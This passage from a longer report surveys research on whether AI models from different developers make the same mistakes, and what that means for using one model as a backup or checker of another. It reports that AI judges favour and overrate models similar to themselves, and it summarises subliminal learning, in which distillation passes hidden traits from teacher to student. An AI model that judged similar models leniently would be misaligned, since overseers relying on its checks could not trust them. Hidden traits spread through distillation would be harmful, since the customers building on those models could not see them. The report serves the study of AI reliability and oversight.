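The launch program is a single, old problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Each had a precise description and a single correct behaviour, so ambiguous wording probably explains little of the results. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that nearly every model solved or failed, as well as solutions that failed any of three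 basic tests.

On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

The researchers then measured how much voting helped. They counted a single solution as reliable on a problem if it passed every test, and a vote as reliable if the majority passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single solutions, 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. They divided each gain by the gain the same solutions would have achieved if they had failed independently. The result was 0.43 for votes of three and 0.44 for votes of five, so voting delivered less than half the gain expected from independent failures, and adding two voters barely changed that share.

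Using different models helped more than anything else:

| What the solutions in a vote of three have in common | Share of the independent gain if they share it | Share if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

This gives some support for buying from different developers, though the choice of models also matters. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three voters and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, a vote of five did worse than the average single solution.

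The calculation treats every test within a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from hard tests that many solutions fail. The cause doesn't matter to a customer, because the vote gives the wrong answer either way.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty solutions made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Yet the 34 solutions failed the tests in 16 different patterns, so a buyer who compared only a few test results could easily mistake such programs for independent ones.

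The strongest models had the most distinctive failures, so the problem might shrink as models improve. But different solutions by the same strong model still tended to fail together, and the study did not include the largest models available.

### Whether several programs are still worth having

Several programs may still be better than one, even if they do not fail independently. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality will beat a single excellent program that took the same total effort, and that their advantage grows as the reliability target rises. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because the NASA data suggest that the advantage shrinks as the target rises.

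Ron and colleagues side with Hatton. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million, and a vote of three failed 131 times. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

These improvements are real, but voting did not produce all of them. In a group of three, two programs that never fail will always outvote a faulty third, and 10,296 groups contain at least two of the 27 perfect programs. Only the other 1,548 groups that never failed avoided failure because their faulty programs failed on different inputs. The average for single programs also includes one that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 average about 173 failures, so testing the programs and discarding the worst one could have achieved most of the fall from 387 to 131.

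If each program failed 387 times in a million and the failures were independent, a majority vote of three would fail about 0.45 times in a million, or about 0.3 at the programs' actual, unequal rates. The real votes failed 131 times in a million, nearly 300 times the equal-rate estimate.

Both readings are fair because they answer different questions. Someone who has one program of unknown quality and can get two more for almost nothing should compare 131 with 387 and take the extra programs. But anyone who multiplies the programs' separately measured failure rates to show that the group hardly ever fails would be badly wrong, as comparing 131 with 0.45 shows. The proposal to let human skills go uses this second kind of reasoning, because it depends on joint failures being rare enough to do without practised staff.

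Hatton compared three ordinary programs with one good one because a customer could not afford to commission dozens and keep the best. AI agents now make this affordable, and the best single program is hard to beat. In the launch experiment, all 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests processed the million inputs without a failure. On the contest problems, GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and Nogueira and colleagues found no combination of models that did better. But finding the best program requires a large set of inputs with known answers.

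## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

An organisation that wants a second AI system will usually buy a finished model from another company rather than commission one, and hope that it makes different mistakes from the first. Researchers can check this fairly easily, because public leaderboards have recorded hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

### Measuring shared mistakes

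How often two models give the same answer mostly reflects how accurate they are, so it is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, while two that are each right half the time will both be right on 25%.

Models can vote the same way because they are all correct, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are dependent. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software packages and concluded that they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, because they tended to vote the same way on a given package. The same formula would count five perfect models as one evaluation, because they would always vote the same way.

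A better measure has to separate shared mistakes from shared right answers. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 800 right. Their errors could overlap a lot (pair 1) or only as much as chance predicts (pair 2):

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 640 |
| Only one right | 200 | 320 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 16 |
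| **Plain agreement** | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| **Agreement when both are wrong** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **CAPA** | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| **Chance-corrected shared errors** | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. In pair 1, the models chose the same wrong option on 60 of the 100 questions they both missed, and in pair 2 on 24 of 40, so both pairs score 0.60. Choosing randomly among three wrong options would give 0.33. The measure's weakness is that it doesn't account for how often both models are wrong, which happened two and a half times as often in pair 1 as in pair 2.

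CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, does distinguish the two pairs. The formula is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement includes questions that both models answer correctly, so it is 0.76 for pair 1. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Here that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. Pair 1 therefore scores (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, rather than its final choice alone.

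Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, leave out the questions that both models get right. They count the questions on which both give the same wrong answer and divide by the number on which at least one is wrong. For pair 1 that is 60/300, or 0.20. The value they would expect by chance is

pA pB / (pA + pB − pA pB) × h

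where pA and pB are the two error rates, and h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question from other models match. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If h is 0.5, the expected value is 0.111 × 0.5, or 0.056. Applying the same correction as in CAPA gives (0.20 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056) = 0.15. Because h comes from what other models actually answered, it allows for questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

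### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from the AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13% for random choice, and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance predicts. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

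The paper also reports how often two models err together, which these figures do not show. On Helm, when at least one of two typical models from different companies was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. For two models that each missed 30% of questions independently and chose wrong options at random, the figure would be about 6%.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how agreement on errors changes with the features of a pair:

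| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 |

On Helm, buying the second model from a different company lowers the expected agreement on errors only from about 62% to 60%. On Hugging Face, changing both the company and the architecture lowers it from 54% to 40%, which is still three times the chance level. Most organisations would want two of the best models available, but more accurate models tend to share more errors. On Helm, this effect is about six times as large as the benefit of switching company.

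Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their question sets, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. They also checked whether hard questions could explain the trend, and found that similarity was almost the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions.

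In a test without right or wrong options, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Compared with human ratings, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company added 0.02 to the correlation, too little to distinguish from zero. The true overlap is probably lower, because any quirk in the human ratings shows up as an error in every model.

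The researchers also used the ratings to simulate 20 employers that each choose a model at random and interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so the 20% figure reflects justified agreement between models as well as shared errors.

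Shared errors matter most when one AI checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Judges also favoured models from other companies that were similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

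### Newer models

Both of those studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including much newer ones such as versions of GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers compared the answers for all 703 pairs of models.

They wanted to know whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. To measure differences in writing, they used a compression program, which shrinks a text by using its patterns. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together than separately. For each of 100 open-ended prompts, they applied this method to 50 responses from each model, and removed the part of the difference that came only from how often each character appeared.

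The chance-corrected rate of shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 among the fifth of pairs that wrote most differently. It barely changed with how much the meaning of the responses differed, averaging 0.141 and 0.139. So a customer who could pick the right pair might roughly halve the overlap in errors beyond chance, but about half would remain even between the most different models tested.

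The 0.086 figure also understates the remaining overlap, because the correction removes errors that the other 36 models tend to make too. Removing them is sensible for finding pairs that are unusually alike, but if a hospital's two systems miss the same tumour, the second has failed as a backup even if every other system would have missed it too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to decide which of two responses was better. Each model was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers also tested three Gemini models. Across all six models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so using different companies'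 models did not visibly reduce the correlation.

The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. The reported accuracies and correlations imply that when a leading model was wrong, another company's leading model was also wrong about 48% of the time, and a small model about 43%. A small model would catch only slightly more of the leading model's errors than the second leading model would. It would also disagree with about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, compared with about 6% for the second leading model.

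A majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3% of the pairs, slightly better than their average of 92%. On a second set of 300 pairs, the vote was right on 68%, worse than their average of 71%.

### Faulty answer keys and tempting wrong answers

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Every model that answers such a question correctly appears to make the same mistake, so two perfect models would agree on 100% of their supposed mistakes. Errors in the key account for a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes when the model is more accurate, so they could produce part of the trend towards similarity.

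Two checks suggest that faulty answer keys are not the main reason weaker models make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found possible faults in the key for 5.5% of their questions. When they removed those questions, the average error that models shared on a question changed by only 5.3%. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for a group of small models, and the correlation of the models' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

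But neither check covers very accurate models, for which errors in the answer key matter most. If 5% of the labels for the first 400 pairs were wrong, and the real errors of GPT, Claude and Grok were completely independent, the measured correlation at an apparent accuracy of 92% would be about 0.56, the same as the reported figure. To explain the correlation of 0.60 on the second set in the same way, about 24% of the labels would have to be wrong. That is a lot, although people often disagree about which of two responses is better. The result for these three models is therefore weak evidence on its own that they make the same mistakes.

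Another objection is that exam writers include tempting wrong options, so models may choose the same one without being similar in other ways. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

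The same thing can happen with a fixed set of labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the errors on those items, the models reported a contradiction where the reference answer had none.

As with the programming contests, why the models fail together makes little difference to the customer. The objection does limit how far exam results apply to other work, because exams may contain more misleading cases than ordinary work does. Ordinary cases can still mislead without being designed to, since some tumours look harmless on a mammogram.

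On multiple-choice tests, two models may also agree because they favour the same letter when they guess, even if they share no beliefs about the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from letter preferences, but it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preferences are therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement between capable models.

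### Tasks without answer options

Questions without answer options are a better test. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open-weight models for rough numerical estimates and measured how many powers of ten each answer was off by. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After they removed that common tendency, the models' average errors on each question were still correlated at 0.60–0.69, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

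Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than that of teams made up of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best team of identical models. The models were fairly small and often wrong by a factor of more than 100, so the result may not apply to leading systems.

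Larger models show similar or higher correlations on other numerical tasks, but these figures are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

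*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models to guess the results of statistical analyses. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96 over 34 numbers. This was partly because the models shared a misreading, tending to estimate the effect of a factor on its own when the analysis measured its effect with the other factors held fixed. A misreading like this could badly hurt a service, but the 34 numbers can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because the same misreading affected them.

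*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results for the proposal. The researchers gave five models 500 everyday calculations, such as the balance of a savings account, without multiple-choice options. The models answered 45–63% of them correctly. The correlation between two models' right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, which the researchers read as a sign that the models partly complement one another.

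That reading is fair, but the overlap is still large. For the least correlated pair, the accuracies and the correlation imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 55% of the tasks that ChatGPT-5 failed on, compared with 37% if their failures were independent. For the most correlated pair, DeepSeek V3.2 failed on about 78% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on, compared with 48% under independence. A backup that fails more than half the time when it is needed is useful, but it falls far short of the backup described in premise 1.

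These correlations measure only whether two models were both wrong, not whether they gave the same wrong answer. On one question about a $50,000 deposit, two models gave the right balance and the other three gave three different wrong ones. A checker comparing any two of the wrong answers would have discovered the problem, but screening lacks this safeguard.

The marking was also strict. An answer had to exactly match the rounded result from an online calculator made by Omni Calculator, where most of the researchers work. Gemini failed a body mass index question by answering 31.8 instead of 31.9. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7% of all errors and arithmetic for another 33.4%, so the correlations are better evidence about small mistakes than about serious ones.

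An AI agent with a calculator could avoid many of these errors. It would still make the others, such as choosing the wrong formula or assuming something false, and the published correlations do not show whether models share those errors more or less often than the ones a calculator would prevent. There is little evidence on agents in general. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or memory, and they expect that adding these could either increase or reduce the differences between models. The closest test so far is the repeat of the anti-missile experiment, in which coding agents from rival companies made the same mistake about circles.

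## Why separately built models resemble one another

Models from rival AI companies share far more errors than chance would produce, probably because the companies use many of the same materials and methods. A customer who wants a backup needs to know which of these cause the shared errors, since developers could change some fairly easily and others hardly at all.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

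In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than they would be among independent systems. In the earlier example where 1% of scans are hard, the ratio for two systems is 100.

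One set of experiments used German loan records and US census answers. In one arrangement, models with different tasks learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people in the same dataset. Error rates were about the same in both arrangements, but the models with shared records generally failed the same people more often, which a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

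The gap closed as the training sets grew, because large separate samples of one population contain much the same information. So two mammography companies could collect scans from entirely different women and still build similar systems, if the scans came from similar populations and the same types of X-ray machines.

The results for shared models were mixed. Many developers start from a foundation model, a large general model that they adapt to a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built on the same foundation model failed together less than classifiers trained only on the celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the photographs. If so, a small dataset that every company uses could cause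 more shared failures than a large shared model.

These models each did a different task. A backup does the same task as the system it replaces, so the two probably share more errors than these models did.

### Shared text and copied answers

Language models learn first from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) says that many developers probably use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, the researcher Emily Wenger says she expected models to give similar answers because they all train on roughly the same material. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim about a drug, every developer who collects those pages trains its model on that claim.

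Overall word frequency does not explain the similarity, though. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that asked for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree". On average, the most common answer to a prompt made up 63% of the answers. If the models had picked words in proportion to how often they appear in text, it would have made up 12%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 answers to the vegetable prompt were "potato". However, this comparison counts words in every context, and people may well write "carrot" more often when they need an example of a vegetable. Shared text could therefore still be the cause.

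More and more training text comes from other models. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) points out that developers collect AI-written text from the web along with everything else. If users publish a mistake made by one company's model, a rival's next model can learn it.

Developers also deliberately train models on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The new model learns to reproduce the wrong answers along with the right ones. Suppose a mammography company saves money by having an existing system label its training scans. Any scan with a cancer that the existing system misses is then labeled normal in the new system's training data. A screening service that bought both systems would have little protection against those misses.

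Distillation can even pass on traits that are invisible in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. For example, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model.

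Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. (A base model has learned from raw text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant.) Hidden traits are therefore mainly a concern for customers whose two suppliers adapted the same base model. As its title suggests, the 2026 paper ties the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. That link would narrow the danger further. But a student can still learn plainly wrong answers from a teacher with a different base model.

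### Designs, tests and people

Most large language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn by predicting the next piece of text. Developers also share software. If two mammography systems shrink images with the same program, and that program blurs away faint calcium specks, neither system can detect them. But similar designs explain only a modest part of the overlap in language models' errors, judging by Kim and colleagues' leaderboard results.

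Companies also measure their progress on the same public benchmarks. Developers fix the errors these benchmarks reveal, so the remaining errors tend to be ones the benchmarks do not test for, and these may be similar at every company. If a benchmark's answer key contains a mistake, developers who want a high score have an incentive to train their models to repeat it.

Staff take their methods with them when they change employers. An engineer might bring a rule for discarding poor-quality training scans. If that rule also discards most scans of very dense breasts, both companies' systems will perform poorly on those scans. Either of these causes is hard to measure because companies keep many details of model training secret.

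### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. This matters most when a backup has to help restore a faulty system. If three models all suggest the same five explanations for a fault, and the real cause is a sixth, consulting all three is no better than consulting one.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to models from seven developers. They measured how far apart in meaning the responses were, with 0 for identical responses and higher values for more different ones:

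| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Write a chain of words from a starting word | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Individually, the models' responses were about as original as people's, but they differed less from one another. Part of this gap came from the form of the responses. When the researchers counted only one-word uses for an object, the gap halved, with distances of 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models. Using models from different developers barely increased the variety. On a longer version of the uses test, the average distance was 0.445 between models from different developers and 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama.

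In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, and analysed 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

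These scores overstate how similar the answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Shared topic and style do not explain all of the similarity, however. In Jiang and colleagues' results, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. But Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people, so their results cannot show whether models are less varied than people.

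Parikh used one-word answers, which avoid the problem of scoring similarity. Older surveys of American students cover 20 of the same categories. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'. When models did not give the most common answer, they still tended to agree on the next one. For example, when they did not name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

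The similarity also seems to be growing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' models on the uses test fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Distillation, shared data and common training methods could each explain the trend, and Patel and colleagues could not separate their effects.

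### Training models to be assistants

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers. They then use preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If raters at two companies favour confident answers, both companies' models may learn to sound certain when they should express doubt.

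Jiang and colleagues identified a way that preference training could also narrow the range of answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared these ratings with scores from reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers that people considered similarly good. A model trained on such scores may learn to favour one answer when several are equally good.

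However, most of the convergence seems to happen before preference training. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, at successive stages of training. The base version gave the 105 models' most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after instruction tuning, then only to 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

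Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that instruction tuning mostly brings out tendencies that the base model already has. They taught a base version of Llama to write metaphors, then added one example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not use the sandwich comparison, and it compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It used an unlikely metaphor only after they included five to seven copies of it.

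They also gave three base models from different developers a request preceded by a cheerful assistant's greeting. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, Llama most often used a river, while the other two used a thief. These metaphor experiments covered only small models and five topics, so we cannot assume that mistakes in medicine or engineering arise in the same way.

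Tuning can apparently introduce a new shared answer too. When asked to "pick a word", the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it chose it 14% of the time. Parikh found that an imaginary random-word tool in the tuning data returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. He did not show that this caused the change, but an arbitrary detail like this could spread if several companies reused the same examples.

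### Modelling the same world

Capable models might become alike even if their developers shared nothing, because they all model the same world. A model represents each image or text internally as a list of numbers, and similar items get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that these representations are converging on a single statistical model of reality as models improve.

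Huh and colleagues suggest that separately built models resemble one another because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They tested this idea by checking how often two models agree on which items are most similar to a given item. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with image models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak.

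*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for convergence comes from how researchers measure similarity. Many measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items and measured similarity again to find out what chance alone would produce. After they corrected for chance, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, which is what Huh and colleagues mainly measured, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

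There are also more ordinary explanations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers share preferences about how to build models, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. They limit their argument to models that do many tasks. A system that only reads mammograms could rely on a shortcut that has little to do with reality.

A backup is no worse for resembling the main system when both are right, as when both recognise a tumour. But models learn from records of the world, and those records contain mistakes. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the training scans always mistook one rare kind of tumour, found in 1 scan in 1,000, for normal tissue. Two systems that learned the labels perfectly would both misread every scan showing that tumour. They would fail together a thousand times as often as two systems with the same error rate but independent failures.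 Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them.

Records also leave out information. The mathematical argument that models converge on reality assumes that an observation preserves all the relevant information, but dense tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray. Two excellent systems would then make the same reasonable guess and both be wrong.

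Deliberate attacks can also carry over from one model to another, so a single attacker can be a common cause of failure.

### Which causes developers could remove

The final stages of training are probably the easiest to change. DeepSeek built two of its models, V3-0324 and V3.2, from the same base model. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times to 35 of Parikh's 96 prompts, while V3.2 did so for 7. On Parikh's scale of how unusual a model's answers are, V3.2 scored 1.6 bits higher, meaning other models were on average about a third as likely to give its answers as V3-0324's. But when Parikh set both models to give their most likely answer every time, the difference shrank to about 0.55 bits. Most of the difference therefore came from randomness, and a screening service would not want a system whose reading of a scan changes from one attempt to the next.

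Customers can do less to make models' answers differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models for original metaphors made their answers more varied in wording and meaning, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Developers could stop training on rival models' answers, and a customer could require this in the contract. Keeping out AI-written web pages would be much harder, since they may carry no sign of where they came from. Private benchmarks would also help, but each company would have to pay experts to write and check its own.

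Shared data is the most expensive cause to remove, because a developer that gives up the shared sources has to replace them without making its model worse. The new data has to record something different, such as ultrasound images of tumours that X-rays miss, or labels based on biopsies instead of radiologists' opinions. The loan and census experiments suggest that separately collecting more of the same kind of data is not enough.

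## Building AI systems to differ

A hospital that wants a second mammography system with different faults from its first has three options. With hoped-for diversity, it buys from another company and hopes that the two developers made different choices. With forced diversity, it requires a difference, such as a system trained on biopsy results when the first was trained on radiologists' opinions. With measured diversity, it runs many finished systems on the same scans and buys the one whose errors overlap least with those of its current system.

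Using separate programming teams or rival AI companies mostly relies on the hope that their products will differ, but those products share many errors. Requiring different development methods should work better. Suppose a project needs five programs, has three equally good development methods, and succeeds if any one program is right. Littlewood and colleagues describe a theorem showing that the project should spread the programs across the methods as evenly as possible. The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit, so someone still has to measure how often the finished programs fail together.

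### Different training data

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers to find out which differences in training most often lead to different mistakes. It paired a typical classifier with others and counted the images that only one of the two got right. Changing the random starting point had the smallest effect on this count. The effect was larger for changes to the training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in increasing order.

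Two models that differed in both training data and objective classified 76.5% and 75.5% of images correctly. Together they reached 83.4%, cutting the better model's error rate by almost 30%. Models trained on different data also had different strengths. One was better than the typical classifier at recognising human-made objects but worse at recognising nature.

Developers of language models could try something similar by using only openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of such text and two models trained on it, which perform about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. A model like this cannot learn a false claim that appears only on unlicensed pages. It can still learn mistakes from openly licensed pages that other developers also use, and scoring about the same as other models does not show that it makes different errors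 from them.

A developer could also train a model only on text written before a certain date. This would keep out later hoaxes and, if the date were early enough, nearly all AI-written text. The model would still share older mistakes with other models, and it would add some of its own, such as recommending a drug that regulators have since withdrawn.

### Different kinds of program

Changing only the architecture seems to produce smaller differences. A transformer can access all the earlier text, while a state-space model such as Mamba compresses it into a fixed-size summary. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared which items five models represent as similar. Pairs that included Mamba agreed less than pairs of transformers (0.23 against 0.39 on one set of items), but even the least similar pair agreed at least 35 times as often as expected by chance. *Comparing Latent Concept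 Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic difference between the features that a small Mamba model and a small transformer learned.

These comparisons concern the models' internals, which may be a poor guide for buyers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that internal differences have little to do with whether models make different errors, and recommends choosing models by their outputs.

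An older kind of model gave more promising results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with RoBERTa, which learns a task from labelled examples. It measured the overlap in two models' errors as the number of documents both misclassified, divided by the number at least one misclassified. In one task, the general-purpose models' overlap with one another averaged 0.63. RoBERTa's overlap with them was only 0.24 in one task and 0.27 in another. Both figures are still above the roughly 0.13 that independent errors would have produced in one of the tasks.

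A low score on this measure does not guarantee a useful partner. If one model misclassifies 10 documents and a second misclassifies the same 10 plus 30 more, their overlap is only 0.25, but the second model corrects none of the first model's errors.

A rule-based program differs more radically because it learns nothing from data, so it cannot repeat a falsehood from the web. For example, a hospital could use one to block any prescription above a fixed dose, whichever AI wrote it. But whoever sets the limit may get it wrong, and a dose limit cannot catch a safe dose of the wrong drug.

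### Formal checkers

A formal checker is a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from fixed rules. An AI can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof. The result does not depend on how plausible the proof sounds, so a bad proof will not pass merely because it resembles good ones.

This can catch errors that ordinary testing misses. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes for real software problems, and a quarter of those that passed the tests still violated the specification on an input the tests didn't cover.

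The specification remains a common cause of failure. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that, in a sample of successfully verified programs, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as AI systems get better at writing proofs, the hard part becomes turning what people want into the right specification.

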